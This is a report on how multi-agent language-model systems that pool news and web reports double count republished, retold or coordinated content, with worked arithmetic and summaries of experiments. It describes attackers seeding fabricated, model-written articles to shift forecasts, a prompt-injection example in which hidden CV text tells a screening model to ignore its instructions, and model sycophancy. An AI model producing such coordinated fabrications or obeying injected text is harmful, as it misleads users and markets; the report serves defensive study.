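# Repeated and coordinated content in multi-agent language-model systems that pool outside reports

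## How language-model agents collect and combine outside reports

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can use tools between steps, most often a search engine. An *aggregating system* uses one or more agents to read what other people have written, such as news articles, web pages, posts and company filings, and combine it into a single judgment, such as a probability, a risk score or an order to buy shares. Each text the system takes in is a *report*, and what the report describes as happening, whether real or invented, is an *event*.

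The number of reports rarely matches the number of events. Two hundred news pages can cover a single factory fire, and a system that treats them as two hundred separate pieces of evidence is *double counting*. This can happen by accident or because someone wrote the pages to cause it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Forecasting systems answer questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm. Given a yes-or-no question, several agents search for news separately and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent then reviews their reasoning and chooses a final probability. On ForecastBench, a public test of forecasts about real events, the system did as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate prediction. *LLM-based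 Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, places such designs on a scale from models that answer from the prompt alone to agents that search the open web and keep adding to their evidence. Systems nearer the open-web end read more text written by strangers.

*TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) describes a trading system with a similar structure, made up of five agents. The first searches the web for financial news and summarizes it as a sentiment score, while the second reads the company's quarterly and annual reports. The third forecasts the share price, and the fourth chooses a trading style. The fifth combines their outputs with the state of the account to decide whether to buy, hold or sell.

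Monitoring systems watch open sources for one kind of event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a service that looks for cases in which AI caused harm or plausibly could. Its news comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The monitor's language models perform fixed tasks in sequence and don't plan their own searches, but the monitor still combines many articles into one database entry. *ARIES* (2026), a system for tracking disease outbreaks, works more like a team. A manager agent splits up a question, assigns the parts to specialist agents, and writes the answer. One specialist reads the World Health Organization's outbreak notices, and another reads the medical literature.

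### One report on its way through

Suppose a news agency reports that a fire has stopped work at a chip factory in Dresden, and forty newspapers print the story.

The story first has to enter the system. The OECD monitor draws on a ready-made feed. The agents of the AIA Forecaster write their own queries and base each new search on earlier results, so an agent that began by asking about car production may find a report of the fire. They also search a mixed collection. As Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a commercial news index contains big publishers alongside press releases distributed for a fee, syndicated copy and outlets of poor reputation.

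Software then extracts the article from each collected page and usually removes some duplicates. Which copies it removes depends on how duplicates are defined. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, assembled 17.4 million English news articles from about 10,600 publishers and removed duplicates by web address. This method removes the extra copy when the crawler collects a page twice, but it would keep all forty printings of the fire story because each has its own address.

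To catch the other thirty-nine, a system has to compare the texts themselves, and the usual tool is the *embedding*: a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Real lists run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Say that "Fire halts Dresden chip plant" gets (3, 4), "Blaze stops production at chip factory in Dresden" gets (4, 3), and "Orchestra opens season with Mahler" gets (4, −3). *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists point the same way. One multiplies the numbers in matching places, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

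cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

All three lists have length 5. The two fire headlines give (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The first fire headline and the orchestra give (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The two fire headlines share few words, so a word-by-word comparison would have rated them much less similar.

*Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using LLM* (Lazebnyi, Tereshkina and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares each new document with the stored ones immediately after collection and discards it if the similarity passes a threshold. A language model then copies the key details from the remaining documents into fixed fields. In the last stage, the software compares several of the model's answers with one another to catch invented details.

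Discarding duplicates takes little computation, but it loses the record that forty papers carried the story. *Clustering* can keep it. A clustering algorithm sorts reports into groups whose members lie close together. Given the three headlines above, it would put the two about the fire in one cluster and leave the orchestra on its own. The system can then treat the cluster as one event and still know its size. *Enhanced Trading Systems with Intelligent Market Analysis* (2026) groups financial news from windows of one to four hours at a similarity of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 and keeps the best article of each group. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) uses a similarity of 0.90 over thirty days and keeps the article nearest the centre of the group. The trading system in *Track or Follow?* (2026) clusters news items without embeddings, by the overlap of words in their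 headlines, so that a syndicated story counts once.

The OECD monitor groups articles in two stages. Event Registry first supplies articles already clustered by event. The monitor then compares the summary of each new incident with those in its own database, finds the ten closest by cosine similarity, and has a language model decide whether any of them should be grouped with the new one. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, so a news story published on day six will probably create a second entry for the same incident, according to the OECD.

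The order of ranking and deduplication also affects which stories an agent sees. The news agent in TradingGroup gives every item an importance score, which is 0.55 times a value from keyword and length rules, plus 0.25 times a ranking model's estimate that the news will have an impact, plus a constant of 0.20. It keeps the highest-scoring items and only then uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates. Forty copies of one story would get nearly the same score and could fill most of the top places. Removing the duplicates afterwards would leave one copy but would not bring back the stories they had displaced.

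A model then reads the remaining reports, mostly through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In RAG, a model answers using documents that the system fetches for the question, in addition to what it learned in training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant. When a user asks for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020, the system finds ACME's results announcement in its store and gives it to the model with the question. The model then answers with the figure from the announcement.

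Lu and Zhang, who follow an established design for forecasting with RAG, describe a system with five steps. The system writes search queries from the question. It retrieves the articles closest to those queries, which in their tests were the top twenty by cosine similarity. A language model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system discards those with low ratings. The model summarises the rest. It then produces five forecasts, and the system takes the median as its answer. Because all five forecasts come from repeatedly sampling one model with the same summaries, the results should be applied to groups of agents only with some caution. Cosine similarity is used here to compare articles with the question, whereas deduplication uses it to compare articles with each other. If one printing of the fire story is close to the question, the other thirty-nine are too, so the search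 tends to retrieve them together.

When a system has several agents, they read in parallel. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster from its published description with ten agents, each allowed six searches of five passages, and found that an agent had about 22 passages available when it made its forecast. They also rebuilt a forecasting system by xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in which eight runs search and forecast independently. In both systems the agents work separately but search the same archive, so agents that agree about an event may all have read the same news agency report.

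An *aggregator* then combines the separate readings into one. It can be a simple calculation, as in the Grok system, which takes the mean of its eight forecasts. In the OECD monitor, language models label every article in a cluster as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and the cluster gets the most common label. If two of the three articles in a cluster were reprints of the same text, the label given to that text would therefore decide the result. The aggregator can also be another model. Alur and colleagues first asked a language model to read and weigh all the forecasts, but it did substantially worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They did better with a supervisor that looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs new searches to resolve them. In Zhang and Stadie's version, the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only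 when the supervisor's confidence is high.

The system makes its decision last, sometimes after correcting the forecast. Language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85. Their system therefore uses Platt scaling, a standard statistical adjustment, to push forecasts away from 0.5. This helps when the model has read its evidence correctly but its forecast is too close to 0.5. If the forecast rose to 0.6 because the model read forty copies of one story, the adjustment makes the error larger.

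### Why one event arrives many times

The Dresden story shows the most common cause of repetition, *republication*. One agency writes a story and many outlets print it, often with a new headline and a trimmed last paragraph. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* scores sentiment per story rather than per article because syndicated coverage would otherwise dominate the signal through repetition, whether or not it was informative. *Agentic AI At Scale*, a post by the GDELT Project, which indexes world news, reproduces a ChatGPT answer that illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In it, an agent reads 500 articles, 350 of them light rewrites of one original, and concludes that the claim is widely confirmed. Nobody in such a case has lied or tried to mislead, but the forty printings provide about as much evidence as one.

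*Retelling* differs from republication in that each account comes from someone who saw the event. If ten people who live near the factory each post about the smoke, and two local reporters go and look, a system that counts fires should still add only one to its total. But the twelve accounts are better evidence than a single account that there was a fire. Retellings are harder to group than reprints because their wording varies more. They can also be hard to tell apart from republication, because many people who post about a fire have only read about it.

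The third cause is *coordinated content*, in which one actor places several texts so that they seem to confirm one another. For their experiments, Lu and Zhang had a language model write fabricated articles of 350 to 500 words in eight editorial styles, including a breaking report, an exclusive, a wire brief, a regional reaction and an expert roundtable. Every article supported the same conclusion, and none mentioned the forecasting question. Such a set looks like retelling because the texts vary, appear under different names and share the same core claims, but one actor produced them all. Some cases fall between honest retelling and outright fabrication. For example, a group of aligned outlets may all pass on the same official claim. The event may well be real, but there is still only one independent witness.

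Reports can share a subject without repeating each other. In *PolyGnosis 2.0*, Wang, Xu and Xian (2026) built a system whose agents compare unusual trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, with world news from GDELT. Over five days in March 2026 they gathered 752 alerts, and professional traders filed 451 of them under one theme, the Iran crisis. A theme that large covers many separate events, so merging its alerts into a single item would lose information, which is the opposite error to double counting.

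### What the attacker can do

The attacker considered here can publish text that the system will read, but cannot change its code, prompts or models. Lu and Zhang's attacker can publish on their own domain, a content farm, a site that imitates a news wire, or a platform open to users. This attacker cannot see the system's queries, and the articles must pass as natural news. Zhang and Stadie assume a weaker attacker, who knows only the forecasting question and gets no feedback. NIST calls this kind of access "resource control", meaning control over the documents and web pages that a model takes in while running, and lists it separately from control of the training data, control of the model, and the ability to query the model.

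Someone trying to manipulate a forecast faces few obstacles, since news crawlers take in tens of thousands of domains without vetting them. The attempt doesn't have to succeed completely, as Lu and Zhang note that moving a forecast by even 0.2 would be worth something to a market manipulator. However, systems differ in how much of their source material outsiders can add to. A stranger can get an article into a general news index far more easily than into the World Health Organization's outbreak notices, which ARIES draws on.

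Someone with this access could also try *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between the instructions it should follow and the data it should only read.

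Suppose a job candidate hides no instructions in a CV but invents a degree. The model screening the CV does what the recruiter asked, and goes wrong because the CV is false. This report is about this kind of deception, which relies on false or repeated claims. Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles contain no instructions to the model and no forecast; they report an invented event and leave the model to draw the conclusion. The countermeasures that David C lists, such as marking which part of a prompt is data or training models to put instructions above anything in the data, do not help against such an article, because it contains no command for the model to obey.

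The two have no settled names. A Google DeepMind classification, summarised in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, separates them as "content injection" and "semantic manipulation". NIST puts the poisoning of a RAG system's documents under indirect prompt injection, because both require only control over what the model reads.

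## What double counting does to a combined judgment

A system's method of combining reports determines how far forty copies of the fire story move its output. Bayesian updating, averaging and voting all produce errors, but the errors differ in kind and grow at different rates.

### Updating, averaging and voting

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose a system puts the odds that the Dresden factory will stay shut for a month at 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. It then reads that the fire reached the clean rooms. Such a report is three times as likely to appear if the factory is going to stay shut as if it isn't, and this factor of three is the report's *likelihood ratio*. The system multiplies the odds by it:

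(1/9) × 3 = 3/9, a probability of 25%

Four more outlets then reprint the report. A system that takes the five printings for five independent reports multiplies by three each time:

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27, a probability of about 96%

Counting each printing as a separate report raises the probability to 50% after two printings and 90% after four. The right answer is still 25%, because the later printings add no new information. Multiplying is valid when reports are independent, and five independent reports would justify 96%. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the log-odds from several agents add up only under *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is fixed, one agent's answer gives no further clue to another's. Reprints fail this condition completely, since anyone who has read one can predict the others word for word.

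Few aggregating systems do this multiplication explicitly, but it is still the standard for judging the probability a model states after reading several reports.

Copies of a report pull an average towards that report's score but never past it, whereas Bayesian updating on the same copies approaches certainty. For example, a trading system might score three good events about a company at +1 each and one bad event at −1. The mean is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which is mildly positive. If the bad event arrives in ten reports instead of one, the mean becomes (3 − 10)/13, or about −0.54, and a signal to buy may turn into a signal to sell. Three reports of the bad event would be enough to bring the mean down to zero. Forty would bring it to about −0.86, and no number of copies could push it below −1.

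In a majority vote, the same four events give three votes to one. Two extra copies of the bad report produce a tie, and a third reverses the result. A side that leads by *d* votes loses its lead after *d* extra copies for the other side and loses the vote after *d* + 1. Two copies reverse a 51 to 50 vote, although they make up only two of the resulting 103 votes. Until the lead is gone, the copies have no visible effect, so someone who tests the system with a single duplicate may conclude that it is robust.

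### How many sources twenty reports are worth

Reports that share an origin can still differ. Two newspapers may start from the same agency story and each add details from a phone call of their own. Statisticians describe such cases with an *effective number of sources*, the number of fully independent reports that would carry as much information.

Suppose *n* reports each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of the fire. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two reports have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the *n* estimates then has variance

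(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) r)

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Twenty reports with a correlation of 0.9 have an effective number of 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.9) = 20 / 18.1, or about 1.1. As the number of reports *n* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

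| Correlation between errors | 5 reports | 20 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, reaches the same formula by separating each report's error into the error of its source and the error its author added in reading or retelling it. The correlation *r* is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source. Averaging more retellings reduces the error their authors added but leaves the source's error unchanged, which is why adding retellings can reduce the combined error only up to a limit.

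The formula assumes that every report is equally precise, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. News coverage often breaks the second assumption. Suppose fifteen of twenty reports are reprints of one story and the other five come from separate reporters. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.55, so the formula gives the equivalent of 1.7 independent reports. That is correct for a plain average of all twenty, because the reprints get three quarters of the weight. A system that counted the reprints once would have the precision of six independent reports.

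Relaxing the assumption of normally distributed errors matters less. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports, compared with 1.88 from the formula. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.27, compared with 1.36. The formula is exact when the reports are fully independent or fully redundant, and slightly too high in between.

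### Copies made inside the system

Everything so far would apply to a single reader, but a system with several agents can create repetition even when its outside sources contain none. If three agents search separately, find the same article about the clean rooms, and each report that a month-long shutdown has become more likely, the aggregator receives three reports based on one article.

The harm depends on how the aggregator combines the agents' forecasts. If it multiplies in a likelihood ratio of 3 for each agent, it arrives at 75% when the correct probability is 25%. If it averages the agents' probabilities, as the rebuilt Grok system does, three forecasts of 25% still average 25%. But averaging cannot correct a mistake that every agent has already made. If each agent read five reprints of one article and counted each as separate evidence, all three would report 96%, and the average would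 also be 96%. An aggregator that then treated the three forecasts as independent would in effect count one article fifteen times and arrive at odds of about 1.6 million to one.

Bara lists other ways a system's design creates such dependence. It can send one source to several agents, feed one agent's output into another, give several agents overlapping search results, or combine repeated runs of the same model. A source can also be summarized, translated and critiqued into versions that no longer look related. A similar problem occurs in the stored notes of long-lived systems. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes agents that write observations and summaries into a shared memory and later settle conflicts by majority vote among the entries. Entries that come from one source can then form a false majority.

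To measure the effect, Bara had a small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. The model had to work out each company's total revenue from figures in the memo, which added up to slightly more or less than the true total. A formula then pooled the model's answers as if they were independent and produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases when the model read a memo once, but in 26.3% when it read the same memo 32 times. Each additional reading narrowed the interval but did not reduce the error in the memo.

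Bara then kept the number of reports at sixteen and varied how many separate memos they came from. The interval contained the truth in 40.0% of cases when all sixteen reports came from one memo, and in 92.7% when each came from a different memo. With sixteen memos, the naive formula did as well as one that was given the source memo of each report, so a large number of reports is harmless in itself. The pooling formula in these tests double counts by construction, so the results measure the effect of double counting but don't show whether a language model would do it.

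The agents also tended to make the same mistakes when reading. Intervals from a formula that allowed for the common memo but assumed independent reading errors still contained the true value in as few as 85.0% of cases, because errors in repeated readings by the same model had a correlation of about 0.72. When Bara's estimates are used in the formula for the effective number, 32 readings of one memo are equivalent to about 2.8 independent reports if only the memo's error is shared, and about 1.2 if the model's shared reading errors are also counted.

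Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), that study compared more than 350 models, and when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree one time in three.

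### Data incest

Engineers who combine readings from radars and other sensors met this problem long before language models, and they call it *data incest*. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, gives a small example in which two sensors watch the same moving objects. The first sensor sends its readings directly to a main computer and also to a second computer, which combines them with the other sensor's readings and passes the result to the main computer. The first sensor's information therefore reaches the main computer by two routes, and is no longer recognizable as the same information on the second. As a result, the main computer understates the uncertainty in its estimates of where the objects are. Removing the link between the first sensor and the second computer raises the stated uncertainty, although the sensors' measurements are the same. Someone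 unaware of the double counting would have preferred the first network because its estimates looked more precise.

Cutting a link works when an engineer controls the whole network. The more general cure is to keep track of which information two estimates have in common and divide it out. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) gives the rule for two estimates based on data sets A and B:

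p(x | A or B) ∝ p(x | A) × p(x | B) / p(x | A and B)

Here "A or B" means everything in either set and "A and B" means only what is in both. The Dresden example shows how it works. One agent has read the news agency's report and a local reporter's own account. Another has read the same agency report and a statement from the fire service. Let the three texts be independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, both agents arrive at odds of 9/9 = 1, or 50%. An aggregator that assumes they read four different texts gets 81/9 = 9, or 90%. If it knows that they share the agency report, it can compute the odds that the shared part alone supports, which are 3/9, and divide:

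1 × 1 / (3/9) = 3, a probability of 75%

Calculating directly from three independent texts gives the same figure, since 27/9 = 3. The division removes the second copy of both the agency report and the starting odds, which the agents also shared.

It is hard to know what the two estimates share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) notes that the exact method has to track where every piece of information came from through all earlier combinations. Without this tracking, false confidence spreads through the network, which engineers also call "rumor propagation". But the tracking takes too much bandwidth to be practical for many sensor networks. When the overlap is unknown, engineers use cautious methods such as *covariance intersection*. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this method avoids overconfidence whatever the correlations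 are, but loses a little precision.

Researchers have since extended the idea from sensors to people and then to language models. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) studies people who learn from what others on a network say and do, and proposes a step that limits double counting. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) shows how double counting can also arise among language-model agents that update their beliefs at different times.

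An engineer can label each radar reading in a sensor network when the radar makes it, but a news article usually reaches an aggregating system without a reliable record of what its author read. Bara proves that the text of the reports cannot, in general, make up for this missing record. Suppose a question has even odds and two reports both answer yes, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The correct probability of yes is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 84.5% if it is independent. The reports may be identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both, and it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in at least one of them.

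### Correlation neglect in people

People make this mistake even when someone explains the shared origin to them. Economists call it *correlation neglect*. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it in a laboratory in Bonn. Participants, mostly students, estimated an unknown number and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased guess of equal quality. In one task the true number was 10 and the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

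One group saw these four guesses directly. The other group saw A's guess of 12 and messages from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's guess with that of one other computer, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Computer A represents the news agency, and the intermediaries represent newspapers that each add a little reporting of their own. The instructions explained this in detail, and participants had to answer control questions correctly before they could start. Since the second group knew A's guess, they could work out the other three exactly. Both groups therefore had the same information and should have answered 7.75, the average of the four guesses. Simply averaging the four numbers the second group saw gives 9.88.

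The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of ten such tasks. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each person on a scale from 0, for someone who fully corrects for the shared source, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The median score was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, with 47 people in each. The mistake cost people in the second group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the tasks but left the second group's median score about the same, at 0.65.

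Most participants either corrected almost fully or hardly at all, which suggests that the hard part is noticing the problem. Other versions of the experiment support this. With only two computers and one intermediary, the median score fell to 0.00. With two computers and three intermediaries, which requires the same arithmetic but puts more messages on the screen, it rose to 0.25. When Enke and Zimmermann gave the same people both kinds of task, so that the difference between the tasks stood out, the vast majority answered correctly.

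In the task where the true number was 10, the people who double counted came closer to the truth than those who didn't, because A's guess happened to be good. Double counting an unbiased source makes some answers too high and others too low, and these errors cancel out over many questions. This makes the fault hard to spot from a handful of results. It also means that honest republication doesn't consistently bias a forecaster towards yes or no, although someone who chooses which report gets repeated can create such a bias.

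### Correlation neglect in language models

Shao and colleagues ran essentially the same test on language models. Each of the 2,976 cases had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on one another, so each case had one correct probability to compare with the model's answer.

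In some cases, the three reports from a source were fully dependent and should have counted as one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, and the open models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B gave them 3.4 and 5.5. Double counting alone cannot produce a weight above 3, because three independent reports deserve only 3. Haiku also gave too much weight to agreement when the reports were independent, counting three as 3.9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the starting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases.

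The two models that got it right were also the only ones run with reasoning switched on, so the results don't show whether they succeeded because they were better models or because they could reason more before answering. Haiku's results suggest that reasoning before answering helps. Haiku could normally write out some working first, and in a later run where it had to give only the answer, its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Opus and Sol also became less exact when the prompt described the dependence in words and left out the figures. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both, though some loss was inevitable because the prompt no longer contained everything needed to compute that answer.

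These were single models reading six short statements with the sources marked. A model that reads forty web pages first has to work out which of them share an origin. The nearest evidence on groups of agents comes from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), in which several agents read one shared feed. The groups accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when the agents decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The agents could give different explanations and still depend on the same unverified link between facts. The paper suggests that agents who pass summaries to one another should record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added, much as sensor engineers track the pedigree of a reading.

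## How language models weigh a claim they read more than once

Web pages usually lack the source labels that Shao and colleagues gave their models, and they may contradict one another. Tests on open models show that when texts conflict, stating a claim twice can influence a model more than who made the claim.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Every question concerned an invented person, building, company or other entity, so no model could answer from memory. The model read two tables about the entity that differed in one detail. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs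 by altering the details of 373 entities.

They recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the two answers, first with no sources shown and then with a source named above each table. Their measure of *source preference* is the change in the probability of answer A:

source preference = P(A, sources shown) − P(A, no sources shown)

Suppose a model sees two tables with different birth dates and, without named sources, gives each date a probability of 50%. If the first date rises to 60% when its table is labelled with a civil registry and the other with a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the original probability removes any preference the model already had for one date. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

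Both the sources and the entities were fictional. Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals, whether named people or social media users, last. Eleven of the models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. A large circulation or follower count also gave a source more weight, and every model favoured a table with a named source over one without.

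### Repeated text and second sources

Schuster and colleagues then set a government registry against social media users and varied how the users' claim appeared. When the registry gave one birth date and two users gave the other, each in a separate table, the average shift towards the users' date was 33.9 percentage points, and all 13 models now favoured it. When the same two users were named together above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the registry's date. When a single user disagreed with the registry but that user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points, and all 13 models favoured the repeated date.

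Naming two users above one table gives the same information as printing the table once for each user, so the 27.7-point difference comes from repeating the table. When the table appeared twice in both cases, naming a second user added only 3.9 points. These models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many users it was attributed to.

An aggregating system could probably remove most of the distortion in a model of this kind by replacing forty reprints with one text and a list of the outlets. But if the forty reports came from separate eyewitnesses, the same step would remove most of the weight they deserve.

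Most models favoured a repeated table with no named source over a single table from a named source, although they had favoured the named source when each table appeared once. The effect of repetition was stronger when neither table had a source. Schuster and colleagues compare it to the *illusory truth effect* in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it even once before.

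### Telling or training a model to ignore repetition

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to discount repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, and warned that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction weakened the bias. It appropriately had more effect on a table repeated under one name than on two users who genuinely agreed. In most cases, however, the models did not return to the ranking they had shown without repetition.

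The second remedy was training. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. One copy, the *teacher*, stayed fixed. The other, the *student*, received a small set of extra parameters that training could change. Each training example came in two versions, one with each table printed once and one with a table repeated. The training minimised this quantity, called the *loss*:

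loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they are identical. The first part keeps the student close to the original model when nothing repeats. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. If the teacher gives 60% to the registry's date on the plain version, the student should give it 60% on both the plain and repeated versions. A further 200 training steps used only the first part, to protect the original source preferences.

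The training examples used newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The results carried over to these new source types when the trained model was prompted to consider its sources. When a government source was set against a table with no source, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source was set against a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

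Training also brought the model's answers for two users in two tables closer to its answers for two users above one table. That removes an inconsistency but probably leaves a second honest witness with little influence. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have solved the problem in their test, where the copies were identical. They note that duplicates are harder to find in a real collection, and that deleting them without regard to source would be inappropriate.

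*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) illustrates a broader difficulty with training models to resist claims. The researchers found about 1,000 parameters in each of two open models that supported deference to a user's mistaken belief. Setting these to zero reduced the deference but also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Schuster and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because its loss accounts for what the model does without repetition, but not for whether the model still responds to new independent evidence.

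The experiments on repetition are also limited because the models had to choose one of two letters, could not reason step by step, and were all open models reading English tables. In a separate test without repetition, Schuster and colleagues offered the answer "Can't be answered", and most models rarely gave it substantial probability. Free-form answers have a related weakness. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting retrieved documents and checked each claim in their answers. Some documents supported and others contradicted about 51% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and prompts asking for balance lowered the share only to about 50%.

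### Identical copies, new wording and different outlets

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested repetition in a setting closer to news. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports supporting each claim and none against it, and asked whether each claim was true. The models were Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run locally, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

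| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

Three identical reprints persuaded both local models in most cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant change, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording doesn't show that reports are independent, because an attacker can have a language model write the variants, as Lu and Zhang did.

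In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repeating one user's table raised Llama 3.2's support for the table's contents, but in Metales and colleagues' experiment, three copies from one outlet did not persuade the model. A difference in tasks could explain this. Schuster and colleagues measured shifts in probability between two conflicting tables, while Metales and colleagues counted true-or-false verdicts on a single claim. A repeated source may raise a claim's probability, but not enough for the model to judge the claim true.

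More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies, Llama 3.2's rate fell to 44% and phi4's to 50%. Prompt length may explain part of the fall for Llama 3.2, whose rate also dropped when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports, but phi4 still accepted 93% in that case. Phi4's acceptance also fell, from 90% to 55%, when Metales and colleagues attributed the same text to Reuters, AP and BBC News, possibly because identical text from three rival newsrooms looked suspicious.

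True-or-false answers understated how much the copies influenced Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model could also answer "Unsure", it called 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. This matters for forecasting systems because they output probabilities, which can move well before a verdict changes.

A single text can also claim wide agreement without being repeated. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and on the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of a wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, to an expert or textbook, or to several independent sources that agreed. Taken together, the credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. Models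 also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%.

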